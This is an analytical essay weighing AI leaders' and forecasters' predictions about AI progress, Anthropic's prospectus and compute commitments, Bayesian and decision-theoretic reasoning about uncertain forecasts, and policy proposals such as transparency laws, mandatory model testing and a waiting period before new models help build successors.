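Amodei made the forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations. He didn't limit it to his company, and for the industry it was clearly wrong. Google, which uses AI heavily, put the share of its code written with AI at more than 30% in April 2025. Amodei later told Patel that the forecast had come true at some places, including Anthropic, which is quite plausible.

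Anthropic's own documents are less exact. According to Webull, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus as saying "a large and growing share". Almost a year after the deadline, neither phrase commits the company to 90%. The second half of Amodei's forecast can't be scored, because he said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code within twelve months.

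The forecast of powerful AI in 2026 or 2027 became firmer as other people repeated it. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei wrote that it could come as early as 2026. A month later he told Fridman 2026 or 2027, but said he didn't fully believe the extrapolation behind those dates. In March 2025 his company told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The company's statement can be checked when its deadline arrives in a few months.

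People will probably argue over whether the forecast came true, because "most fields" is broad and Amodei's definition comes with no list of tests. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also allows powerful AI to use a different architecture, combine several models or learn from a different kind of training. The forecast could therefore come true even if scaling today's models failed to produce powerful AI.

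Altman correctly forecast that models would reach novel insights, but this was a modest success because they had already done so by the lowest reasonable standard. In May 2025, before he wrote, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had found a faster way to multiply certain small matrices. The Riemann proof meets a demanding standard for novel insight.

Hassabis has made fewer forecasts whose dates have passed. In January 2025 he said his drug company, Isomorphic Labs, planned to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later he was aiming for the end of 2026. He missed the first date, but it was a target rather than a forecast. His newer range for AGI, late 2028 to late 2029, contradicts the later date he gave in May 2025.

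LeCun's forecast is the most clearly wrong of those in the table. He told Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, but chatbots were explaining this within about a year.

Marcus's forecasts have been more accurate about products than about the direction of progress. OpenAI released no GPT-5 in 2024, as he expected. In November that year he told TIME that "now it seems like we are stuck". He gave no measure or deadline, so this can't formally be counted as a failed forecast. It fairly described OpenAI's pretraining at the time but was a poor guide to what models would be able to do two years later. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Wilkins reported in *Long Way to The Top* that Marcus thought AI did not seem to be getting much better.

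Marcus also deserves credit for making forecasts that can clearly be proved wrong. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet that AI would not be able to do five things in 2029. One was to turn arbitrary proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check. After the Lean version of the Riemann proof, that prediction looks likely to fail three years early. His predictions about other tasks, such as working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, still look much safer.

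### Why a few hits prove little

Only four of the eight forecasts in the table have come due, each from a different person. This is far too few to measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Even ten resolved forecasts from one person would not be enough. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90% each time has a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer right, while one who says 90% but is right only 70% of the time in the long run has a 15% chance of getting nine or more right.

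Most leaders' forecasts also lack probabilities. If Altman's "likely" meant 55%, the fact that he was right is weak evidence of good judgement, but if it meant 95%, being wrong would have counted quite heavily against him.

The investor Nathan Benaich is unusual in publishing a list of predictions every autumn and grading it a year later. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) introduces the latest list with three of his past successes, including his prediction that Nvidia would fail to buy the chip designer Arm. But he gave himself only two hits on last year's ten predictions, along with five partial hits and three misses, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026). His stated rule is that every condition in a prediction has to be met, so on a strict reading he got two out of ten.

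A low hit rate can be respectable when the predictions are bold, but Benaich doesn't give probabilities, so nobody can tell how bold he meant his to be. This year's list ends with "AGI 2027" and, as Lee complains, doesn't define AGI. Benaich will therefore have to decide what he meant by it before he can grade the prediction in a year.

### What groups of forecasters expected

Forecasts from groups that answer fixed questions are easier to check. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran a tournament on long-term risks with 80 subject experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Participants gave probabilities for AI models' future scores on several tests and for an AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute later checked how much probability each group had given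 to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on every question, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Their median date for the Olympiad medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. Faster progress in general would produce all four results, so they amount to less than four separate failures. But earlier forecasters had made the same mistake. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of what the best score on the MATH benchmark would be in June 2022. They predicted about 13%, and the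 actual score was 50%.

The tournament's results support deferring to people who know the field, at least for questions like these. On the Olympiad, the experts gave the true outcome nearly four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But these experts were not company leaders, so the result is no reason to trust Amodei's forecasts over an academic's.

The same institute now runs a panel of experts and superforecasters called LEAP. Lee reports on its survey of April and May 2026, which defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median forecast for AGI was 2050. Amodei gives powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by early 2036, 14 years before the panel's median date. His definition is at least as demanding in most respects, so the difference in definitions explains little of this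 gap.

The 2022 results are a reason to suspect that the LEAP panel's date of 2050 is too late. They don't show by how much, because the panel is a different group, answered after four more years of progress, and was asked about something much broader than a test score.

AI researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. As a group, the researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the date researchers gave for the same question a year before.

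Sceptics often cite a survey from the 2025 report on the future of AI research by AAAI, an international association of AI researchers. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The respondents chose to take part, and about two thirds worked at universities, so selection favoured sceptics rather than the optimists drawn to AI companies. The question also gave no date by which AGI would have to arrive. More importantly, it was about whether scaling is enough to reach AGI. Someone could doubt that and still expect the next thousandfold increase in compute to bring very capable models. Hassabis, who suspects that one or two big ideas are missing, might well have answered with the majority.

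The AI100 report of November 2026 contradicts the forecast more directly. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) describes AI100 as a century-long study of AI's development based at Stanford University. According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), the report says that scaling is hitting limits and that AI "is not yet paying its way". This is a panel's agreed judgement, with no sample or survey question behind it, and "hitting limits" has no threshold that could later prove the claim wrong. The economic claim is easier to defend than the technical one. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell unusually fast in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with pretraining hitting a limit that year.

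Some outsiders have predicted faster progress than actually occurred. The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, described AI taking over AI research in 2027. They later checked the scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 and estimated that real progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Lee reports that by April 2026, Kokotajlo expected AI that could replace an AI company's human programmers to arrive in 2028.

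Outsiders have mostly underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise. Company leaders have expected people to use the technology sooner than they did, as Amodei did with the industry's code and Altman did with software after GPT-4. These errors don't cancel out, because they concern different things. Someone who wants to know what models will be able to do should correct for the outsiders' underestimates, while someone planning for jobs or revenue should worry more about the leaders' early dates.

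### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, on 26 October 2026. False or misleading statements are riskier for the company there than in an interview, because American investors can sue over those in a prospectus.

The threat of being sued mostly discourages excessive optimism, though. A long list of risks protects a company from lawsuits, so its lawyers have good reason to include unlikely ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of Anthropic's filing is about 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. A warning in such a list is weak evidence that Anthropic thinks the event is likely.

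Anthropic's prospectus shows how much a slowdown in capability would hurt the company. Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its core plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Customers can cut their use fairly quickly, but some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Missing some of its obligations could trigger defaults on others.

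Anthropic tells investors that it has underestimated its compute needs in the past, and that overestimating them now could leave it paying for expensive capacity it doesn't use. *AI: Anthropic's S-1* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company expects revenue growth to slow, possibly significantly. But Anthropic also warns that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

Anthropic's commitments are enormous relative to its business. Mills gives $750 billion for computing, while Parekh and Mowshowitz put the total at about $800 billion. Parekh's breakdown includes $161 billion in five-year leases for Google's chips through Broadcom and $115 billion for Google Cloud. After Anthropic amended the filing in November, *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026) put the total at nearly $900 billion, most of it stretching into the 2030s.

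Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so the $800 billion in contracts equals roughly twelve years of revenue at that rate. In the second quarter it spent 48 cents on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. To keep that ratio while paying $800 billion, it would need almost $1.7 trillion in revenue over the life of the contracts.

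This could work out. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times what it had been a year earlier, and compute cost $2.51 per dollar of revenue at the start of 2025. Marcus (2026), in *Just say no to Anthropic’s IPO*, looks at the same liabilities and says he would not buy the shares. Marcus could be right about the shares even if Amodei is right about the models, because a company can build what it promised and still charge too little or owe too much.

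### Why spending shows belief but not truth

A company that signs contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars probably believes its own forecasts, so its spending is better evidence of what it believes than what its chief executive says in interviews.

Spending on data centres doesn't show how strongly a company's leaders believe that scaling will continue. Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion, and returns $500 billion if scaling continues and nothing if it stops. It is worth building if they think the chance that scaling continues is above 20%. If lenders and guarantors would absorb $60 billion of the loss, the company would gain $400 billion or lose $40 billion, so (ignoring interest) it should build if they put the chance above about 9%. Competition can lower this threshold further, since a company that waits may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

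The limits a company sets on buying compute can reveal more about its leaders' confidence than its purchases do. Amodei told Patel in February that if he bought enough compute for a trillion dollars of yearly revenue and only $800 billion came in, nothing could save Anthropic from bankruptcy. He was therefore buying less than his most optimistic forecast would justify. That caution fits his 50% estimate for powerful AI within three years better than it fits his talk of very high conviction.

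Investors can learn from a company's spending what its leaders believe, but not whether they are right. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid huge amounts of optical fibre, partly because many people believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It was doubling about once a year. Traffic kept growing and the fibre eventually proved useful, but several of the companies went bankrupt first.

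### Updating on an interested witness

A confident statement is evidence for a forecast only to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to make it if the forecast were false. Bayes' rule makes this exact. Write the credence as odds (the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false), then multiply by the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false)

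Suppose a leader would make a confident statement 90% of the time if scaling were going to continue and 60% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. Hearing the statement would then raise a 50% credence that scaling will continue to 60%, since odds of 1 become 1.5, and an 80% credence to about 86%.

The 60% is a guess, and the answer depends on it.

| Chance of the same statement if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Credence after starting at 50% |
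|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90% |
| 30% | 3 | 75% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 53% |

The right row depends on how soon the leader's forecast can be checked. If Altman says that a much better model is coming within months and it never appears, he will soon look foolish, so roughly 10 to 30% seems reasonable. A claim about the next ten years carries little risk of embarrassment, so 60 to 80% seems closer.

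Forecasts from a second and third leader add less evidence than the first. If three leaders' statements were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would raise a credence from 50% to 77%. But the leaders have read the same papers and face the same investors. If all three would sound confident 85% of the time when the claim is true and 50% of the time when it is false, the combined ratio is only 1.7, which raises the credence to 63%.

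Leaders' statements deserve far more weight when they go against the leaders' interests. Using the same numbers as before, a leader would fail to sound confident 10% of the time if scaling were going to continue and 40% of the time if it weren't. Hearing such doubt should therefore lower a 50% credence that scaling will continue to 20%, while hearing confidence should raise it only to 60%. This is why outsiders could learn more from OpenAI employees' complaints about Orion than from another optimistic post by Altman. Routine hedges should hardly change anyone's credence. Amodei, for example, said he wasn't certain when he was optimistic, but he would probably have said so either way.

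The calculation also shouldn't count the same evidence twice. Amodei's confidence rests partly on public loss curves and benchmark trends. A reader who has already taken those into account should compare how likely he would be to sound confident, given the same data, if the trend were going to continue and if it were about to break. If those probabilities are 90% and 85%, his statement raises the reader's credence in the trend continuing from 50% to about 51%.

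## How to plan on a confident but uncertain forecast

However much readers discount what the leaders say, they will still give the forecast some probability, perhaps 60% or 85%. Whether that is enough to act on depends on the benefits and drawbacks of the action.

### The credence a decision needs

Suppose a precaution costs $1 and prevents a loss of $20 if the forecast comes true. It is worth taking if you think the forecast has more than a 5% chance of coming true, because the expected saving is then more than $1. A sceptic who puts the chance at 10% and an enthusiast who puts it at 90% should both take the precaution, without first having to settle their disagreement about AI.

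Now suppose a commitment gains 1 if the forecast is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. Its average result is

p − 10 × (1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. At 90% the commitment loses 0.1 on average, and at 95% it gains 0.45. Amodei gave both of those numbers for powerful AI within ten years, in a single conversation. The difference between them is irrelevant to the precaution but reverses the answer on the commitment.

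The same rule covers both cases:

credence needed = loss if wrong / (loss if wrong + gain if right)

| Gain if the forecast is right | Loss if it is wrong | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 75% |
| 1 | 10 | 91% |

The precaution is in the top row because it saves 20 and costs 1. The 5% credence it needs assumes that the loss is certain if the forecast is right, and that the precaution is certain to prevent it. If powerful AI would cause the loss in only one case out of five, and the precaution would prevent half of those losses, it saves only 2 on average when the forecast is right, and the credence needed rises to 50%. Two people who agree about scaling can easily disagree about a policy because they disagree about these other numbers.

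### Why the average can mislead

Averages are a good guide for someone who makes many similar bets and can survive the bad ones. A company might stake everything it owns each year on a bet with a 90% chance of tripling its money and a 10% chance of losing it all. On average its wealth would grow 2.7-fold a year, or about 20,000-fold in ten years, but it would have a 65% chance of going bankrupt by then.

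In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. For this bet, that stake is 85% of the company's wealth, which would roughly double its money in a typical year. Under Kelly's formula, the stake rises with confidence but reaches 100% only when winning is certain.

Irreversible decisions also need more than a positive expected gain. A developer that withholds a model's parameters can still publish them next year, but can't take them back after publishing. Suppose that waiting a year would show whether the forecast behind the commitment above is right, but would halve the gain. Someone with 90% credence in the forecast would gain 0.45 on average by waiting, but lose 0.1 on average by committing now. Waiting remains the better choice up to a credence of about 95%. The chance to decide later with better information has a value of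 its own, which economists call option value.

A forecast can also be right about what will happen but wrong about when. If a company's loans fall due in 2028, customers who arrive in 2029 will do little to help it repay them. Telecoms companies that laid fibre in the 1990s had this problem when demand came later than they expected.

### Amodei's trillion-dollar purchase

Amodei faced all these problems when he decided not to buy enough compute for a trillion dollars of yearly revenue. He told Patel that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold a year. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so he had to decide well in advance how much compute to have at the end of 2027. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring revenue to $1 trillion a year by then. He could have ordered compute costing $1 trillion a year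 to match, or $5 trillion over five years, but he thought revenue of only $800 billion would then have bankrupted the company.

The next table compares several outcomes with that bill. It leaves out every cost except compute.

| What happens to revenue | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| It grows tenfold a year | $1,000 billion | None |
| It grows 8.9-fold a year | $800 billion | $200 billion |
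| It grows fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| It grows tenfold a year but starts a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

The $800 billion case involves a very small forecasting error. On the tenfold path, revenue passes $800 billion five weeks before it reaches $1 trillion, so lenders might well cover the gap if growth were continuing. Amodei's other cases, growth of fivefold a year or a delay of one year, illustrate his point better. A company in the bottom row would owe ten times its revenue even though it had been right about nearly everything.

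Small errors do less harm, because a company can move compute between customers and research. In Amodei's hypothetical example, a company spends $100 billion on compute. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. If customers need only $30 billion of the compute, revenue falls to $90 billion and the company loses $10 billion, but its researchers get $70 billion of compute instead of $50 billion.

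A company can also buy too little compute. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $67 billion a year, well above the $42 billion or so that the optimistic tenfold path gives for the middle of that quarter, and the company told investors that it had underestimated its need for compute. Its total commitments have since grown to nearly $900 billion, still less than a fifth of the $5 trillion. Amodei may still have been right to refuse the larger purchase, because a bet that could ruin a company can be worth refusing even if it would have won.

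### Whether the caution fits the confidence

Patel thought Amodei was buying data-centre capacity like someone who expected AI to produce trillions of dollars of value in about ten years. He argued that a country of geniuses would be worth so much that anyone who expected one within three years should want the biggest data centre possible. The geniuses could start their own companies or work on AI research if JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want to hire them.

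Amodei answered that he was much surer when the technology would arrive than when customers would pay for it. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is easy for one programmer to install. But a large company needs approval from its lawyers and security staff, and has to justify the cost to managers and plan how 3,000 developers will use it. Medicine takes longer still, and people are still trying to eradicate polio decades after getting a vaccine.

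Patel had already called this kind of argument "cope", an excuse for what models can't yet do. He pointed out that an AI can read all of a company's files in minutes and that copies of a tested model need no further vetting. An AI should therefore be easier to take on than a new employee, and companies hire people all the time.

Amodei's caution would largely make sense even without the argument about slow adoption. He gave powerful AI only about a 50% chance of arriving within three years, and the trillion-dollar purchase would have needed the revenue in less than two. Someone could therefore be 99% sure of powerful AI within ten years and still refuse the purchase. Even if he had put the chance of the technology arriving in time at 50%, and the chance of customers then paying quickly enough at 30%, the purchase would have had only a 15% chance of working out.

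Patel's suggestion that the geniuses could do AI research is harder to answer, because they would then be valuable before any outside customer hired them. Amodei replied that spending $1 trillion a year on compute would not bring substantially more than spending $300 billion. This assumes that returns to research will keep diminishing as they do now, which a country of geniuses might change. His stronger reply is that if the geniuses arrive in mid-2028 and the company bought its compute for mid-2027, it may go bankrupt before they can do any research.

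Slow adoption could become an excuse for any disappointing revenue, but Amodei limited that excuse by saying he found it hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030.

### From a plausible danger to serious preparation

A company needs high confidence to buy a trillion dollars of compute. In its 2023 statement of its views on safety, Anthropic argued that preparing for rapid progress needs much less. Its argument has these steps:

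1. More training compute has predictably improved AI, and the compute used for the largest models has grown very fast.
2. There is room for more growth, because training a model costs far less than a scientific project like the Large Hadron Collider.
3. AI could therefore match people at most intellectual tasks within about a decade, and perhaps sooner once it speeds up AI research.
4. Such AI could cause a catastrophe, because nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe and because competition could push companies or countries to use unsafe ones.
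5. This picture may be wrong, but it is too plausible to dismiss with confidence.
6. When a mistake could be disastrous, people should prepare for a danger that may never come.
7. Companies, governments and civil society should therefore put serious effort into research and planning.

The argument's second step is out of date. Spending on AI chips and data centres is now approaching $1 trillion a year, so cheap training is no longer a reason to expect further growth. But the argument can still hold without this reason, because its conclusion requires only that the danger is plausible.

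The argument for preparing early also relies on two premises that Anthropic didn't list: that preparation reduces the harm, and that it has to start before anyone is sure of the danger. If a government could build the necessary defences in a week, it could wait until the danger was clear. Anthropic argues for starting early because signs of the worst situation may be "sudden and hard to spot". It compared supervising a very capable AI to a novice judging a chess grandmaster's moves.

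Anthropic planned its research for a range of cases. In the optimistic case, existing safety methods are largely sufficient, and the main problems are misuse and economic disruption. In the intermediate case, a catastrophe is possible, but a large research effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and the company's job is to prove that and warn the world. Anthropic aimed most of its work at the intermediate case because that is where research can change the outcome most. This choice makes sense even for someone who thinks the intermediate case is less likely than the optimistic one.

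### Objections to preparing on a possibility

An argument that combines a small probability with enormous stakes can seem to justify anything. In the philosophical problem called Pascal's mugging, a stranger claims he can kill a quadrillion people and threatens to do so unless he is given a wallet. Almost any chance that he is telling the truth, multiplied by a quadrillion deaths, outweighs the loss of the wallet.

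Anthropic's argument is mostly safe from this objection, because Anthropic considered its picture more likely than not. Even the LEAP panel of forecasters, whose median date for AGI is 2050, gives the event a substantial chance. But the objection still applies to particular projects. Suppose the forecast has a 50% chance of coming true, a disaster follows 5% of the time, and a project would prevent one such disaster in a thousand. The project then has a one in 40,000 chance of preventing a disaster. It might still be worth funding if it is cheap, but the "one in a thousand" is probably a guess. If it is an equally good guess that the project has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster, the calculation doesn't support funding it.

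Narayanan and Kapoor reject such probabilities altogether in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). According to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary (2025), they argue that insurers can set prices from records of past accidents, while estimates of AI risk have no comparable foundation. Planning around thresholds partly resolves this objection. If a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 5%, planners don't need to know whether the true figure is 20% or 80%. They do need to know if a policy is worthwhile only above 60%, and the objection has no good answer yet in such cases.

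Preparing for dangerous AI can also make it arrive sooner. Anthropic believes many safety problems appear only in large models, so it builds large models to study those problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but argues that a leading company can get others to improve their safety practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says rivals then become much more interested in those practices.

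Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that this encourages rivals to race on capability as well as on safety, and that a company could set the same example from second place. Amodei concedes that it could, though less powerfully. Nobody has measured the two effects. If Anthropic's safety work cut the risk of a disaster from 10% to 7%, but the extra competition added 4 points, the risk would be 11%. This is a serious objection to building frontier models for the sake of safety, but it has little force against stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic, which doesn't make anyone's model better.

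People who act on a forecast can also help make it come true. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of a healthy bank that fails because its customers hear it is failing and withdraw their money. Investors who expect scaling to work pay for the chips that allow it to continue. Their belief can therefore fulfil the forecast's fourth premise, continued growth in compute, data and money, but it can't make a model's loss fall or turn a lower loss into a new ability, as the first two premises require.

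A forecast can also make itself less likely to come true, if its warnings persuade developers to slow down. Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what people do, so he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. A government deciding whether to subsidise data centres should therefore start with the conditional forecast and add the effect of its own decision, because that decision can affect how fast compute grows.

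### Planning without agreed probabilities

When people can't agree on the probabilities, they can look for a plan that does tolerably well in every scenario. The next table gives invented losses for three plans.

| Plan | Progress stalls | Progress continues steadily | AI rapidly speeds up its own development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Build tests and defences | 2 | 4 | 20 |
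| Halt large training runs | 15 | 12 | 10 |

One way to choose is to compare each plan with the best plan for each scenario. Doing nothing is 40 worse than the best plan if AI rapidly speeds up its own development, and halting is 15 worse if progress stalls. Building tests and defences is never more than 10 worse, so a planner who wants to limit the biggest regret will choose it.

This method avoids probabilities but still requires people to agree on the losses. If rapid self-improvement were ten times as bad under the first two plans, building tests and defences could turn out 190 worse than halting, and halting would become the robust choice. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) reasons similarly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing AI developers to people driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who should stop the car instead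 of slowing down a little.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about the opposite mistake. They expect AI to transform society over decades, and argue that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding harm wherever it comes from. The journal club's summary divides their measures into four groups:

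- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical and policy skills that any defence would need
- measures that help whatever happens to AI
- measures that make sense only if people keep control of AI

The last group shows that their plan also rests partly on a forecast. The rest is close to a robust plan, though it works best when society has time to adapt. Amodei notes that attackers with biological weapons have a strong advantage over defenders, so resilience may not be enough against the worst attacks. Narayanan also advises policymakers to "promote diffusion", the spread of AI through the economy. This would speed up the benefits but could also give investors the revenue they need to fund further scaling.

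Narayanan and Kapoor have since found some agreement with the team behind *AI 2027*, who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. Members of both groups co-wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025). According to an abstract of the article, it supports openness by developers, independent audits and the capacity for governments to track AI, and opposes letting AI improve itself without monitoring. If people with such different forecasts want the same policy, the case for it probably doesn't depend much on whose forecast is right.

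### Triggers and the cost of waiting

Governments can also keep a costly measure in reserve and decide beforehand what would trigger it. Amodei recommends something close to this for jobs in his June 2026 policy essay. Governments would first track the jobs lost to AI and could then offer wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when people have to take a lower-paid job. Long-term income support would probably become necessary if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour.

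A trigger has to leave enough time to respond. Suppose a law takes 18 months to pass and the danger grows with METR's time horizon, which has recently doubled every 89 days. The horizon would grow about 70-fold while legislators worked, so the trigger would have to be set at one seventieth of the dangerous level, when the danger might still look remote. If an agency already had the power to act within 60 days, the horizon would grow only 1.6-fold before it acted, and the trigger could be set at just over 60% of that level. This is a strong argument for creating the power early, even if nobody plans to use it yet.

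Anthropic's experience with its voluntary policy, which ties safety requirements to its models' abilities, shows how early triggers can go wrong. Amodei writes that a fixed list of requirements for future models is very likely to include some that hardly matter but take up 95% of the effort, and to miss some of the biggest risks. A company can rewrite its own policy fairly easily, but amending a law may take years.

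This is one side of the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, who described it in 1980. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is widely used and hard to change. Here is a made-up example in which a rule that addresses the right risk is worth 20:

| When the government acts | Chance that the rule addresses the right risk | Cost of the rule | Average gain |
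|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 1 | 5 |
| In one year | 60% | 3 | 9 |
| In two years | 80% | 9 | 7 |

The best choice is to wait one year, learn more and then act. But if every year without a rule causes damage of 5, the average gains become 5, 4 and −3, and the government should act now even though it knows little. Whether to wait therefore depends on how fast the government is learning and on what could happen in the meantime.

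Amodei's advice has changed along these lines. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are useful to study, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Others could reasonably object that he never said beforehand what evidence would change his mind. In February he told Patel that stronger laws might be justified later in the year, and by June he had decided that they were.

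### Transparency laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 depend least on the forecast. Amodei describes this approach as requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. He says safety advocates, including Anthropic, supported measures like these partly because they preserve options and prepare for a faster response.

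Disclosure rules can't stop a dangerous model, but they are less burdensome than a ban, so they are justified even if rapid progress is unlikely. They would also remain useful if progress stalled, because people would go on using the existing models and having accidents with them. The reports might also show that some fears were exaggerated. Lawfare quotes Amodei as writing that an honest search for evidence "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

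### Mandatory testing

Amodei's June plan would let the government do that. Outside experts would test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research. The government could block a model if the tests showed an unacceptable danger. Under the framework that Anthropic published alongside Amodei's essay, the rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

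Much of this plan would make sense even if no better model ever appeared. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. A government doesn't need a scaling law to justify testing for such abilities. But testing whether AI can do AI research would become less urgent if progress stalled, since the main purpose of those tests is to give warning of faster progress.

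The compute threshold would become outdated even if spending stopped growing. If better algorithms made compute three times as effective each year, in two years a developer could match today's 10²⁵ FLOP model with about 10²⁴ FLOP and avoid the rules. Someone would have to keep lowering the threshold or replace it with a test of what models can do. The power to block models could also be abused whether or not progress continued, so Amodei would limit it to the four risks and asks for protection against political favouritism.

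The framework's measures for society as a whole depend even less on the forecast. They include screening synthetic gene orders, watching for new outbreaks and replacing old software in power grids and other critical systems. These measures would help even if the forecast were wrong, because pandemics and hackers existed before language models.

### A wait before the next model

Amodei's November 2026 plan relies most on the forecast. Anthropic wrote in June that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its own successor, was "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. Amodei now proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that time, nobody could use a much more capable new model to improve the abilities of future models.

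Suppose developing the next model takes 180 days with the current model's help, and a newly trained model speeds up the work by the factor in the left column. During the wait, researchers can use only the older model.

| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 150 days | 152 days | 163 days |
| 2 times | 90 days | 97 days | 128 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 31 days | 86 days |

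Even the 75-day wait adds less than two weeks to development when AI helps only a little, but it makes development take almost five times as long when AI makes research ten times as fast. The rule therefore causes little delay if fears of runaway progress are wrong and a lot if they are right. If progress stalled completely, there would be almost no delay, because only a much more capable model triggers the wait. Customers could also use a new model during the wait, since the rule restricts only work on making future models more capable.

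Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) points out that this is far shorter than the wait Amodei recommends for everyone, and links the difference to investors' pressure on the AI companies. Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models lead to an AI that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days would delay it by at most 84 days. At a tenfold speed-up, by the same arithmetic as in the table, they would delay it by 76 days, while six waits of 75 days would delay it by about 13 months. A 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year, compared with four to six under the legal proposal.

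The company also delayed the first training phase of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls this "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At the recent pace, METR's time horizon grows about 1.4-fold in six weeks. A company that waited much longer on its own could fall behind without slowing the others much, which is the main argument for a rule that covers everyone. Häggström rejects this as an excuse not to wait, because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay regardless of what its rivals do.

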